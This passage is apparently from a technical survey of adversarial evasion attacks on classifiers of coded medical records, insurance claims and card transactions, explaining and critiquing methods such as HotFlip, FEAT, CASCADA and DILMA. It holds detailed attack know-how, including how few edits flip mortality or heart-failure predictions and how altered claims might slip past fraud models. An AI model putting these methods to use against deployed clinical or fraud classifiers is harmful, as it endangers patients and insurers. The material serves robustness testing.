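A gradient-based greedy search recomputes the gradients after each replacement, but it can still miss edits that work best together. Suppose edit A has an estimated gain of 0.5 and edit B has one of 0.4, but the best edit after A adds only 0.1 while the best edit after B adds 0.6. A greedy search chooses A and ends with a total gain of 0.6. A beam search keeps several partial solutions at each step. If it keeps two, it retains B and reaches 1.0.

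Ebrahimi and colleagues score a series of edits by adding up their estimated gains, computing each gain on the record after the earlier edits have been made. A beam search of width ten takes at most about 50 forward and 50 backward passes to make five edits, compared with 7,900 runs for the greedy search without gradients. In their experiments, the greedy version of HotFlip was less effective than the beam search, especially at producing confident errors.

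When Ebrahimi and colleagues needed many altered texts quickly, they computed the gradient only once and made all the top-ranked replacements together. On a medical record, this could waste edits. If one sign of lung disease is enough to raise a classifier's score, removing one of two lung codes may not lower it, and the gradient on the original record cannot show that removing the second would then lower it a lot.

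Greedy and beam search cannot prove that they have found the smallest set of edits that works. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) describes how A\* search can. It treats every altered version of an input as a point in a graph, and every permitted edit as a link with a cost. Costs can differ between edits, as in Kireev and colleagues' cost model. A\* explores the lowest-cost routes first, guided by a lower bound on the cost still needed to change the prediction. The paper derives this bound from the classifier's robustness to continuous changes, which is easy to compute for logistic regression but usually impractical to compute exactly for a deep network.

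### Moving an embedding and rounding to a code

Attacks designed for images can also be adapted to codes by moving a code's embedding freely and then replacing the code with the one whose embedding is nearest to the new point. Two common choices are DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every value by ε. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) warns that gradient methods in discrete spaces pass through points that are not valid inputs. For codes, moving from such a point to the nearest valid code can undo the attack.

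In the example above, FGSM with ε = 1 moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (2, −1). The original code is 1.41 away from this point and both candidates are 2 away, so rounding to the nearest code restores the original. The original stays nearest however large ε becomes. If the tester excludes the original, the two candidates tie, although their estimated gains are +0.2 and −0.2.

DeepFool looks for the shortest move that changes the prediction. It uses the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score. Treating the margin as a linear function, it moves the embedding to where the margin would reach zero, recomputes the slopes there and repeats if necessary. The step is

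(margin / ‖g‖²) × g

where g is the direction in which the margin falls fastest, with a length equal to the slope. Suppose the margin is 1.2 and g is (0.4, −0.2), so ‖g‖² is 0.2. The step is (2.4, −1.2) and ends at (3.4, −1.2). The nearest code is now the useful candidate at (2, 1), by 2.61 to 2.68. But its estimated effect is to lower the margin by 0.2, only a sixth of what the move before rounding achieved, so the prediction would probably stay the same.

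HotFlip scores only real codes, so it avoids rounding, but its slopes may also change over the distance between two codes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, make the same point about words. They add that synonyms may have very different embeddings, so the nearest embedding may not belong to the word closest in meaning.

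Even slight curvature in the loss can make a replacement lower the loss when the gradient predicts a rise. If the true gain of the candidate at (2, 1) is 0.3 below the estimate of 0.2, the replacement lowers the loss by 0.1. This error tends to grow with distance. A code at (6, 5) lies in the same direction from the current code as (2, 1) but five times as far away, so its estimated gain is 1.0. Codes with extreme embeddings therefore tend to rank highest, though their estimates are the least reliable. A sensible precaution is to run the top 20 or so replacements through the target and keep the one that raises the loss most, which takes about 20 forward passes per edit.

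### Vital signs and laboratory results

Only a few researchers had adapted these methods to patients' records by 2024, when Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cited three attacks on healthcare models. In the earliest, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun and colleagues altered vital signs and laboratory results rather than codes. These values are continuous, so the attack needed neither rounding nor a choice among discrete candidates. Sun and colleagues wanted to find the measurements where a small error could change a prediction of death in hospital.

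Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each of 37,559 records had 19 measurements at 48 hourly points, which makes 912 values. They rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. A recurrent LSTM network predicted death with a ROC AUC of 0.909. To attack a correct prediction on a record X, they searched for an altered record X̃ that minimised

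max(Z_y(X̃) − Z_ỹ(X̃), −κ) + λ Σ|X̃ − X|

Here Z_y and Z_ỹ are the network's scores, before conversion to probabilities, for the original prediction y and the wrong one ỹ. The first term falls as Z_ỹ rises relative to Z_y, and stops falling once Z_ỹ exceeds Z_y by κ, which is commonly set to 0. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute changes to all 912 values. A higher λ makes the attack concentrate its changes on fewer values.

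At each step, the search moves the record along the gradient and then applies soft thresholding, which shrinks every change by λ and sets any smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.05, changes of 0.30 and 0.04 become 0.25 and 0. Sun and colleagues ran the search with several values of λ for each patient and selected the altered record with the lowest √(MAP² + 2 × PP²), where MAP is the largest single change and PP is the share of values changed.

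They then combined the attacks on all patients into a susceptibility score for each measurement at each hour. The score is the largest change that any patient's attack made to that measurement at that hour, multiplied by the share of patients whose attack changed it. If attacks altered creatinine at hour 48 in 20% of patients, and the largest change was 0.3, the score would be 0.06. Adding the scores for all 48 hours gives a total for each measurement. One extreme patient can determine the largest change, so the average change would be more stable.

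For more than half the patients the network correctly predicted would survive, an attack could change the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the values (some 27 of 912), each by no more than 0.15. Changing predictions from death to survival was harder, perhaps partly because of the training method. Only 11.1% of the patients died, but Sun and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which probably made it more likely to predict death. On the test data, only 41% of its predictions of death were correct.

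The attacks mostly altered measurements from recent hours. For changing a prediction from survival to death, sodium had the highest total score (0.64), followed by the partial pressure of carbon dioxide (0.61) and bicarbonate (0.57). For the opposite change, creatinine had the highest score (1.95), followed by sodium (1.48) and lactate (0.72). Lactate ranked sixteenth for the first change, so a single ranking for both directions would have hidden its importance for the second.

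Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use such scores to decide which tests to repeat and how often. This needs more evidence than they provide, because the scores describe one network's decision boundary. For one patient, lowering creatinine helped turn a prediction of survival into one of death, although failing kidneys usually raise creatinine. Muscle loss can lower it, so the pattern might be real, but it might equally be a quirk of the network. Sun and colleagues also filled in many of the 912 values with the patient's average where measurements were missing, and an attack on a filled-in value does not identify a test that anyone could have got wrong.

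Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, extended the idea from single entries to patterns over time. Their attack, TSAttack, uses the temporal structure of MIMIC-III records. They use the altered records to identify the patterns in a patient's history that the prediction is most sensitive to, and propose these patterns as a guide to monitoring. As with the susceptibility scores, a pattern that affects the network's prediction need not matter to the patient's health.

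### Coded visits

Soft thresholding has no equivalent for codes, but limiting the number of changes still makes sense. Sun and colleagues gave a clinical reason for doing so. Adding both hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither would probably amount to recording a new cardiovascular illness.

In *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) presented LAVA, an attack for sparse, high-dimensional records that extend over time, which is the form that coded visits take. LAVA decides which features to change, and how, by jointly modeling a saliency map and the target's attention weights. The saliency map shows how strongly the target's output responds to each input, much like the slopes in HotFlip. The attention weights are like those in RETAIN.

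LAVA is designed to make as few changes as possible and to keep the likelihood of detection low, but this does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. The attack also requires access to the target model's internals, unlike MedAttacker, a later black-box method by Ye and colleagues.

On target models with attention, LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, recall is the share of positive patients that the classifier finds, and the curve plots one against the other at every threshold. A classifier that guesses has an AUPR equal to the share of positive patients, so 0.08 is no better than guessing if 8% of the patients are positive, and worse if more are. LAVA uses attention as one of its signals, so the result may not apply to networks without it.

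### How close a greedy search comes to the best attack

If a greedy search fails to change a prediction, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed a better combination of edits. Wang and colleagues found conditions that limit how far a greedy search can fall short of the best combination. They describe a record as a set of switches, one for each possible code in each position. Adding a code turns a switch on, deleting a code turns one off, and replacing a code turns one switch off and another on.

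Let g(S) be the highest score for the wrong class that an attacker can reach by making some or all of the changes in a set S. The attacker wants the set of at most K changes with the highest g(S). This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the record. The greedy method starts with an empty set and in each round adds the change that raises g most. Since the attacker may leave out earlier changes, the search has to test each new candidate with every subset of them. In the sixth round, the five earlier changes give 2⁵ = 32 subsets to test for every candidate.

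Greedy searches do well when returns diminish, meaning that each change adds less the more changes are already in place. Mathematicians call such functions submodular. For them, the greedy result is always at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible. Classifiers of records often break this condition, because two codes may matter only in combination. Wang and colleagues therefore use the submodularity ratio, which measures how far a function departs from it:

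γ = min Σ [g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S)] / [g(S ∪ A) − g(S)]

The sum is over the changes a in a further group A, and the minimum is over all choices of S and A. If two edits each raise the score by 0.1 alone but by 0.5 together, their ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A greedy search reaches at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score. Suppose the best five edits would raise the wrong class's score from 0 to 0.9. The greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 0.57 if γ is 1, but only 0.35 if γ is 0.5, and a score of 0.35 would not change a prediction at a threshold of 0.5.

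To put a lower limit on γ, Wang and colleagues assume that the classifier's score has limited curvature. Two numbers, m and M, bound how far the score can depart from a straight-line estimate. If m is positive, the score is strongly concave and γ is at least m/M. Deep networks are rarely concave, and for m ≤ 0 the limit is

γ ≥ 1 / (2ψM), where ψ = 1 + k²|m| / (2‖∇f‖²)

Here k is the number of edits and ∇f is the gradient of the score for the switches concerned. The guaranteed minimum can be very low. With invented but moderate values of M = 1, m = −0.1, k = 5 and ‖∇f‖² = 0.1, ψ is 13.5 and γ is at least 0.037, so the search is guaranteed to reach only 3.6% of the best score.

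The analysis is therefore more useful for comparing classifiers than for certifying one attack. It suggests that smooth classifiers are easier to attack well with a greedy search, so a low success rate on an irregular classifier may mean that the search was poor. A tester should try another method before calling that classifier robust. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much the proof covers. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), who include three of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, write in *AdvCat* that earlier work had shown greedy search to be optimal only for classifiers with non-negative parameters, a condition they call unrealistic.

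Wang and colleagues left the preservation of meaning to later work, noting that the rules depend on the field and that a tester can add them to the search. To reduce computation, they shortlisted candidates with orthogonal matching pursuit, a method for building a good approximation from a few components. The attacker treats the switches as if they could take any value between 0 and 1, computes the slope of the score for each, and keeps the places with the steepest slopes. These are essentially HotFlip's one-hot slopes, but here they only produce a shortlist. The search then runs the shortlisted changes through the classifier in combination with earlier ones.

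### A comparison on heart failure records

In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) compared this method with several others on the records of 7,314 patients. Each patient had between 4 and 200 visits, with diagnoses from a vocabulary of 4,130 ICD-9 codes. The target was an LSTM that predicted heart failure, and each attack could make up to six changes.

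| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Queries per record | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | No | 0.84 | 58,000 | 482 |
| Greedy search on a gradient shortlist (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | 0.94 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Plain gradient attack | Yes | 0.94 | 204 | 2.34 |
| FEAT with a random shortlist | No | 0.94 | 7,108 | 167 |
| FEAT | Yes | 0.94 | 20 | 0.35 |

FEAT is Bao and colleagues' own method. It keeps the gradient shortlist but replaces the greedy search with a multi-armed bandit, a procedure named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each shortlisted place in the record is a machine, and the payout is the wrong class's lead over the right one after a change there. FEAT tries each place once. It then repeatedly chooses the place with the highest value of

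average payout + √(α × variance × log t / n) + log t / n

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the search has chosen that place, and α sets how much it explores. The last two terms are large for places it has rarely tried. The work grows linearly with the number of rounds, whereas the greedy search doubles its combinations each time.

The theory behind the formula assumes that rewards stay steady, but each edit to a record can alter the effect of the next. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for this case. They recompute the shortlist each time about a third of the budget is used, which means every two rounds when six changes are allowed, and report that rewards changed little over such short intervals. They justify concentrating on the most sensitive features with a theorem from the group's earlier paper, *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against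 Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, which analysed what makes such classifiers vulnerable.

Four quite different attacks in the table each succeeded on 94% of the health records. On the other datasets, the plain gradient attack did much worse than FEAT, with success rates of 78% against 97% on restaurant and business reviews, 59% against 92% on network security logs, and 67% against 91% on malware. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to particular features in the health records being sensitive. A few codes apparently had such a strong effect on the heart failure score that almost any reasonable search found them. The full greedy search probably did worse only because each attack was limited to 1,000 seconds.

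This helps a tester with limited time, since a plain gradient attack may be enough for a first check of a similar model. It is weaker evidence that the heart failure model was wrong about 94% of altered patients, because the attacks used no medical knowledge. Some successful attacks probably changed the correct answer, for example by deleting the only sign of a serious heart condition.

FEAT's 20 queries include only requests for the classifier's scores, not the gradient computations, so an outsider could not attack a cloud service with 20 requests. The version with a random shortlist, which needed 7,108 queries, is a better guide to black-box attacks. Orsini and colleagues used black-box search in AdvCat, a robustness assessment for categorical data. Its greedy and bandit searches need only the target's predicted labels and confidence scores.

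## Searching the embedding space of whole records: the Monte Carlo and CASCADA attacks

HotFlip chooses each replacement for its effect on the classifier, without checking whether the new code fits the rest of the record. When Fursov and colleagues ran it on news headlines, it often inserted the same few influential words, turning "tiny memory card for mobiles launched" into "tiny memory card for economy economy". In March 2020, they proposed attacks that instead alter a numerical representation of the whole sequence. A neural network trained on real sequences then converts the altered representation back into a sequence. One change to the representation can alter several codes together, and the network tends to produce combinations that occur in the data.

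Their attacks all follow the same steps:

1. An encoder turns the record x into an array of numbers, z₀ = E(x).
2. The attack moves from z₀ to a series of new points z₁, …, z_N.
3. A decoder turns each point into a record D(zᵢ). The attack counts the edits in this record and runs it through the classifier.
4. The attack keeps the record with the fewest edits among those that change the prediction. If no record changes it, the attack keeps the one with the lowest score for the original class.

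Fursov and colleagues call this a black-box setting and write that the attacker has no access to the target. But the third step requires a classifier's score and label for every candidate. They generated 100 candidates for each attack, so if that classifier is the target, attacking one record requires 100 queries.

### Learning to restore damaged records

Fursov and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together, as one network, to restore damaged sequences. They damaged each training sequence at random by deleting, inserting or replacing an entry, or by swapping two. For example, the network might receive 401.9, 724.2, 496 and have to output the original, 401.9, 250.00, 496. The training loss is much like that of a masked language model. To restore a damaged diagnosis, the network has to learn which codes tend to occur together. The task needs no fraud labels, so anyone with enough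 similar records can train such a network.

The encoder and decoder are both LSTM networks. The encoder reads the sequence in both directions, and the decoder writes one code at a time with a beam search. An attention mechanism lets the decoder use the encoder's outputs for individual codes. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many short runs of entries two sequences share, with 1 for a perfect copy. Adding attention raised BLEU from 0.39 to 0.82 on the insurance data, and damaging the training sequences raised it only slightly more, to 0.83.

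### Random jumps and the Monte Carlo walk

The simplest attack adds normally distributed noise with variance σ² to each number in z₀ and decodes the result. Fursov and colleagues call this a random walk, although every jump starts from z₀. If σ is tiny, the decoder will usually return the same record each time, and if σ is large, it may return a record that bears little resemblance to the patient's.

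The Monte Carlo attack (MCMC, for Markov chain Monte Carlo) is a real walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended. The attack proposes a random step, decodes the new point, counts the edits w and obtains the classifier's label. It accepts the step with probability

α = exp(−w/σ_wer − [label unchanged]/σ_class)

where the bracket is 1 if the label is still the original one and 0 if it has changed. If the attack rejects the step, it stays where it was. The constants σ_wer and σ_class set how strongly the walk avoids edits and unchanged labels. With σ_wer = 2 and σ_class = 1, the rule works out as follows.

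| Proposed record | Exponent | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 edits, label changed | −2/2 − 0 = −1 | 0.37 |
| 2 edits, label unchanged | −2/2 − 1 = −2 | 0.14 |
| 3 edits, label changed | −3/2 − 0 = −1.5 | 0.22 |
| No edits, label unchanged | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.37 |

At these settings, the walk is equally likely to accept the unaltered record and a successful attack with two edits, and less likely to accept a successful attack with three. In general, a changed label offsets σ_wer/σ_class edits. A tester who would count a success with six edits therefore needs this ratio to be at least 6, or the walk will tend to drift back towards the original record.

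The rule as printed scores only the proposed point. The usual Metropolis rule divides α for the proposed point by α for the current point and accepts the step with that probability, or always if the ratio is above 1. Suppose the walk moves from a record with two edits and an unchanged label to one with two edits and a changed label. The Metropolis rule always accepts this step, whereas the printed rule accepts it 37% of the time. The Metropolis rule accepts the reverse step 37% of the time, and the printed rule accepts it 14% of the time.

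Under both rules, the improvement is 2.7 times as likely as the reverse step, so in the long run they favour the same records to the same degree. But the walk stays at its current record more often under the printed rule, so it may not get far from its starting point when the attack generates only 100 candidates.

The printed algorithm also leaves rejected proposals out of the list of candidates. At the settings above, it would discard 63% of the two-edit successes it found, even though it had already decoded them and obtained their labels. Keeping every decoded record as a candidate would improve the attack without further decoding or labelling.

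### Following a gradient with CASCADA

Random steps are inefficient because most of their length goes in directions that hardly affect the classifier. If z has 256 numbers, a random step typically moves only about a sixteenth of its length in the direction that lowers the score fastest. CASCADA follows a gradient instead. It looks for the point z that minimises

C_s(z) + λ · WER_deep(z, z₀)

Here C_s is the score that a substitute classifier gives to the original class, and WER_deep is a deep Levenshtein model, a neural network that approximates normalised edit distance. Both networks take the encoder's output directly, so the attack can compute their gradients with respect to z without decoding anything.

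The constant λ sets how heavily edits count against a point. Suppose one point has a substitute score of 0.40 and a distance of 0.17, and another has a score of 0.10 and a distance of 0.50. With λ = 1, the sums are 0.57 and 0.60, so the first point is better. With λ = 0.5, the sums are 0.485 and 0.35, so the second is better, although its record needs about three times as many edits.

Gradient descent moves z a short distance at each step in the direction that reduces the sum fastest. CASCADA saves the points along the route, decodes them after the last step and chooses among the decoded records by exact edit distance. The Monte Carlo walk must decode each proposal before taking the next step, which is slow with a deep decoder.

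Fursov and colleagues compared the attacks on headlines, insurance records and two sets of bank transactions. In the bank data, the classifier predicts a customer's age group or gender from a short series of card transactions. These are the results against an LSTM classifier, with edit distance given as a share of the sequence's length.

| Prediction | Attack | Accuracy drop | Edit distance | NAD |
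|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Random jumps | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Age | Monte Carlo | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Age | CASCADA | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Age | HotFlip | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Gender | Random jumps | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Gender | Monte Carlo | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Gender | CASCADA | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Gender | HotFlip | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The age results are the best evidence that the gradient helps. The Monte Carlo walk and CASCADA changed the sequences by the same amount, but CASCADA reduced accuracy by more than twice as much. The gender results are harder to compare because Fursov and colleagues tried but failed to match the attacks' edit distances on this dataset. The sequences had 10.25 transactions on average. The Monte Carlo walk made about seven edits to each, enough to make it practically a different customer's record, while CASCADA made about two.

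HotFlip's accuracy drop, the smallest of the attacks, understates its effect. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 to the NAD average, so a NAD of 0.98 means that HotFlip changed at least 98% of the predictions that were originally correct, usually with a single edit. Accuracy fell by only 0.35, probably because the attack also turned wrong predictions into right ones. Replacing entries one at a time changed more predictions per edit than searching the space of whole sequences.

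The decoder does make the altered sequences look more natural. The log perplexity of CASCADA's altered age sequences was 4.05, compared with 4.83 for HotFlip's, so a language model assigned each entry about 2.2 times the probability on average. The difference on headlines was smaller (6.33 compared with 6.76), and some of CASCADA's headlines are nonsense, such as "artificial memory card for hewitt pistons". Fursov and colleagues conclude that their attacks outperform the baselines, but that depends on how much weight a tester gives to naturalness.

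Fursov and colleagues tried 599 configurations on the gender data, varying settings such as the learning rate, λ and the beam width, but none combined a large drop in accuracy with a very small edit distance. Most reasonable settings gave broadly similar results, so a tester probably doesn't need to search as widely.

### How accurate the learned distance is

Exact edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. CASCADA therefore needs the deep Levenshtein model. Fursov and colleagues trained one for each dataset on about two million pairs of sequences. Most pairs were a sequence and an altered copy of it, but they added pairs of unrelated sequences so that the network would also learn large distances. A network M turns each encoded sequence into a vector, and the model compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them.

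This model's average error is about as large as the change from one edit. Fursov and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, the insurance records have an average length of 5.75, so one edit changes the true distance by about 0.17 (1/5.75). A more detailed comparison by Fursov and colleagues gives an error of 0.18 for the insurance data, slightly more than one edit. CASCADA's penalty may therefore fail to distinguish a record with one edit from one with two.

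This problem would be much worse for longer records. In a heart failure record of 164 codes, an error of 0.15 would amount to about 25 edits. The reported figure is an average that includes pairs of unrelated sequences, so the error for very similar records could be smaller. Measuring the error on pairs that differ by one, two and three edits would show whether it is, and CASCADA has to distinguish between these distances.

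The distance model's error affects which records CASCADA finds, but not the edit distances it reports, because the last step counts the edits exactly. A poor distance model can make a classifier look more robust than it is by causing the search to miss a record that would have changed the prediction with one edit.

There is also a problem with the printed formula:

WER_deep(z, z′) = ½ (cos(M(z), M(z′)) + 1)

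The formula gives two identical sequences a distance of 1 instead of 0, because their vectors are identical and so have a cosine of 1. In a loss, this term would push gradient descent away from the original record.

This is probably a misprint. *Neural text normalization leveraging similarities of strings and sounds* (2020) describes the same kind of network but trains its cosine to match 1 minus the normalised edit distance, a similarity that is correctly 1 for identical strings. Subtracting the printed formula from 1 would turn it into a distance.

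Geometry also makes it unlikely that the training followed the printed formula. For three records of about six codes, each one edit away from the other two, the formula gives every pair a distance of 0.17 only if their vectors are about 131 degrees apart. Three vectors cannot all be more than 120 degrees apart from one another, so no network could learn these distances exactly.

Anyone who implements CASCADA should still check that the distance between a record and itself is 0, even when reusing published code. The published chapter by Fursov and colleagues links to a code repository. kandi's *dilma*, a third-party software listing, describes that repository as an implementation of DILMA, the attack the group presented three months later. DILMA has a redesigned distance model, so code written for it may not match the formula above.

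Even the corrected distance has zero gradient at z₀, because the cosine of two identical vectors is already at its maximum. CASCADA's first step therefore depends only on the substitute classifier, and the distance term starts to keep z close to z₀ only once z has moved.

### Limiting the permitted edits

An attacker who can only add codes to a claim needs an attack that never deletes or replaces them. Fursov and colleagues give the encoder-decoder a list of permitted operations, for example {add, replace, delete}, as an extra input alongside the sequence. These are the same operations used to corrupt the training sequences. However, nothing in the described method prevents the decoder from producing a record that requires a forbidden operation.

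The training may even teach the wrong operation. If the training sequences are damaged by adding codes, the network learns to restore the original by removing them. An attacker who can only add codes would need a network trained on sequences with codes deleted, so that it learned to add them. Replacing and swapping codes do not have this problem, because each is undone by the same operation.

The only test of these limits used headlines. Allowing only replacements reduced accuracy by 0.59, and allowing only swaps reduced it by 0.61. Allowing only additions reduced it by 0.62, as did setting no limits. Fursov and colleagues conclude that all types of attack perform comparably.

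The result for swaps suggests instead that the decoder ignored the limit. The target was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs and give rare words more weight. Unless these features also counted pairs of neighbouring words, swapping words could not have changed any prediction. Yet accuracy fell by 0.61, so the attack must have changed the words themselves.

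The edit distances also raise doubts about how useful the limits were. If the attack limited to additions really had only added words, its average distance of 0.51 would mean it roughly doubled the length of a typical headline. A similar change to a claim with six codes would add about six more, which a claims department might well notice.

A tester can enforce the limit after decoding. If the limit allows only additions, the tester discards any candidate that does not keep every original code in its original visit. Restricting the beam search is more efficient. At each step, the decoder can then only copy the next original code or insert a new one. The success rate should count only records that comply with the limit.

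Another option is to apply a Monte Carlo search directly to the edits. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a thesis on attacks against text models, does this for words with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which uses a more general form of the Metropolis rule. A version for medical codes could propose only permitted edits. It would not need a decoder, but it would lose what the decoder has learned about which codes occur together.

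### When the decoder does not reproduce the record

CASCADA and the random attacks rely on z₀ decoding to the original record. The BLEU score of 0.83 on the insurance data suggests this often fails. For comparison, a record of six codes with only the last one wrong has a BLEU score of 0.76. If the decoder makes such an error at z₀, it is likely to repeat it at nearby points, so every candidate starts with an unintended edit.

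The deep Levenshtein model cannot detect this error because it compares z with z₀, and the (corrected) distance at z₀ is 0 even if the decoder has already replaced a diagnosis. The final edit count includes the replacement, but a changed prediction may then be due to the decoder's poor copying rather than the search.

Testers should therefore decode z₀ without moving it and report how often this alone changes the prediction. If an attack changes 60% of predictions, and encoding and decoding alone changes 25%, the search has added only 35 percentage points. The records in that 25% may still be valid adversarial examples if the altered codes would not change the correct answer, but a tester could have found them without a substitute model or gradient.

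The decoder's errors are probably not random either. A network trained to repair damaged sequences tends to replace unusual entries with common ones, which is a problem for records of rare diseases and an even bigger one for fraudulent records. Almost all the insurance records are labelled honest, so the network mostly learns what honest records look like, and it may "repair" a fraudulent record by removing the fraud instead of disguising it.

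In the DILMA paper, the group later criticised this reliance on a single embedding space. A similar problem arises when an attack moves one code's embedding and rounds to the nearest code, because rounding can undo the move. Here the decoder maps the embedding back to a whole record at once, so a small step may change nothing or rewrite several codes.

### When the substitute is misleading

CASCADA can also fail because the substitute's score does not predict the target's. The two classifiers may have learned different things from the data. The target also takes a list of codes as input, while the substitute takes z, and most points z do not correspond exactly to any record. The substitute's training records cover only a small part of this space, so gradient descent can find a point where the substitute's score is low but unreliable.

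Fursov and colleagues tested the attacks against both an LSTM and a logistic regression. On the bank data and headlines, CASCADA's NAD was 26% to 28% lower against the logistic regression than against the LSTM. The substitute is a neural network that uses the LSTM encoder's output, so it may fit the logistic regression poorly, but this probably explains only part of the difference. The NAD of the random jumps, which don't follow a substitute's gradient, was also 11% to 23% lower, so the logistic regression may have been harder to fool.

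HotFlip's NAD sometimes fell much more. On the age data, it dropped from 0.93 against the LSTM to 0.32 against the logistic regression, below CASCADA's 0.48. But on the gender data and headlines, HotFlip scored higher than CASCADA against both classifiers. Searching whole sequences may transfer better to a different classifier, but one dataset out of three is weak evidence.

If CASCADA fails on a record, a tester can find out why by encoding the decoded record again and scoring it with the substitute. Suppose the move from z₀ to z lowered the substitute's score from 0.9 to 0.3. If the decoded record's score returns to 0.9, the decoder undid the move, and a better decoder or a larger step may help. If the score is still 0.3 but the target's prediction has not changed, the two classifiers classify that record differently, and the tester needs a substitute that matches the target more closely.

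## Fine-tuning a language model to write altered records: SamplingFool and DILMA

CASCADA compresses a whole record into one array of numbers, and its decoder may not reproduce the record from that array. Three months after CASCADA, the same group replaced the encoder and decoder with a masked language model, which scores every code in the vocabulary separately for each position in the record. A model trained on real records gives high scores to codes that fit the surrounding ones. For example, if the surrounding codes include metformin and hypertension, it should score type 2 diabetes well above a hip fracture.

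*Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* uses these scores in two attacks. SamplingFool draws altered records at random from the model. DILMA (differentiable language model attack) also tunes the model to make it more likely to write records that a substitute classifier gets wrong.

### Sampling altered records

SamplingFool passes the record through the model and obtains the scores, called logits. If p_ij is the logit of code j at place i, the probability of drawing that code is

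q_ij = exp(p_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(p_ik / τ)

The constant τ is the temperature. When τ is near zero, the attack almost always draws the code with the highest logit. At very high temperatures, it draws every code equally often. The DILMA paper sets τ to 1.8 for medical data.

Suppose a record has six codes, and at each position the model gives the original code a logit of 2 and the only alternative a logit of 0.

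| | τ = 1 | τ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping each code | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Average number of changes | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Chance that nothing changes | 47% | 18% |
| Chance of three or more changes | 3% | 17% |

Temperature has a much larger effect with a realistic vocabulary. If the original code has a logit of 8 and 1,000 other codes have logits of 0, the chance of keeping the original is 0.75 at τ = 1 but only 0.08 at τ = 1.8. Each alternative is still unlikely at the higher temperature, but their combined probability is 0.92. A tester therefore shouldn't copy a temperature from another dataset without counting the edits it produces.

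The attack draws many records and keeps the one that most misleads a classifier. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) applies SamplingFool to sequences of card transactions. Its version hides randomly chosen transactions and has the language model fill the gaps. Hiding an entry makes a change more likely because the model can no longer copy it. If the model assigns the original entry a probability of 0.3 from the context alone, it will replace that entry 70% of the time at τ = 1.

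They used a temperature of 2.0 and found little benefit in drawing more than about 100 samples. They report drawing 100 in the main text but 200 in the appendix. On data about customers leaving a bank, the attack changed an average of 14.78 entries in sequences averaging 48.4, yet 69% of the predictions stayed the same. Random sampling makes many of its edits in places that hardly affect the classifier.

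The samples looked fairly realistic by two measures. On one dataset for predicting customers' ages, 80% of the inserted transaction types already occurred in the same customer's history, compared with 57% for an attack that moved embeddings with FGSM and rounded them. Perplexity was also lower, at 4.28 compared with 4.71. But drawing types in proportion to their overall frequency scored better on both measures (99% and 3.02), even though it ignores context. Both measures evidently improve when the inserted entries are common, so they can't show that a sampled diagnosis suits a particular patient.

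SamplingFool is also unlikely to find an altered record that the model rarely generates. If a useful altered record has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, 100 draws have a 63% chance of including it. If the chance per draw is 0.1%, this falls to 10%. DILMA fine-tunes the model to make useful altered records more likely.

### The five steps of DILMA

For each record x, DILMA starts from the pretrained language model and repeats five steps:

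1. It passes x through the model to obtain the logits.
2. It draws an altered record x′ from these logits, using a method called Gumbel-softmax.
3. It computes the substitute classifier's probability for the true class, C_y(x′), and the edit distance that a deep Levenshtein model estimates, DL(x′, x).
4. It combines these two numbers into a loss, runs a backward pass and updates some of the language model's weights.
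5. It uses the updated model to produce a new altered record, which becomes a candidate.

DILMA fine-tunes the language model separately for each record and then restores the pretrained weights, whereas fine-tuning usually adapts a model to a new task once. Without this reset, changes made for one patient would carry over to the next, and the results would depend on the order of the patients. At 30 iterations per record, a test on 1,000 records would need 30,000 updates.

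### A gradient through a random choice

The backward pass in step 4 can't get a useful gradient through the draw in step 2, because a tiny change to a logit usually leaves the drawn code the same and occasionally switches it to another. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) get around this in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* by separating the randomness from the logits.

They start from a known method for sampling from a list of probabilities. For each code, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes g = −log(−log u) and adds g to the code's logit. It then chooses the code with the highest sum. The chance of choosing each code equals its softmax probability. In the example with logits of 2 and 0, values of g of −0.19 and 2.97 give sums of 1.81 and 2.97, so the sampler chooses the alternative.

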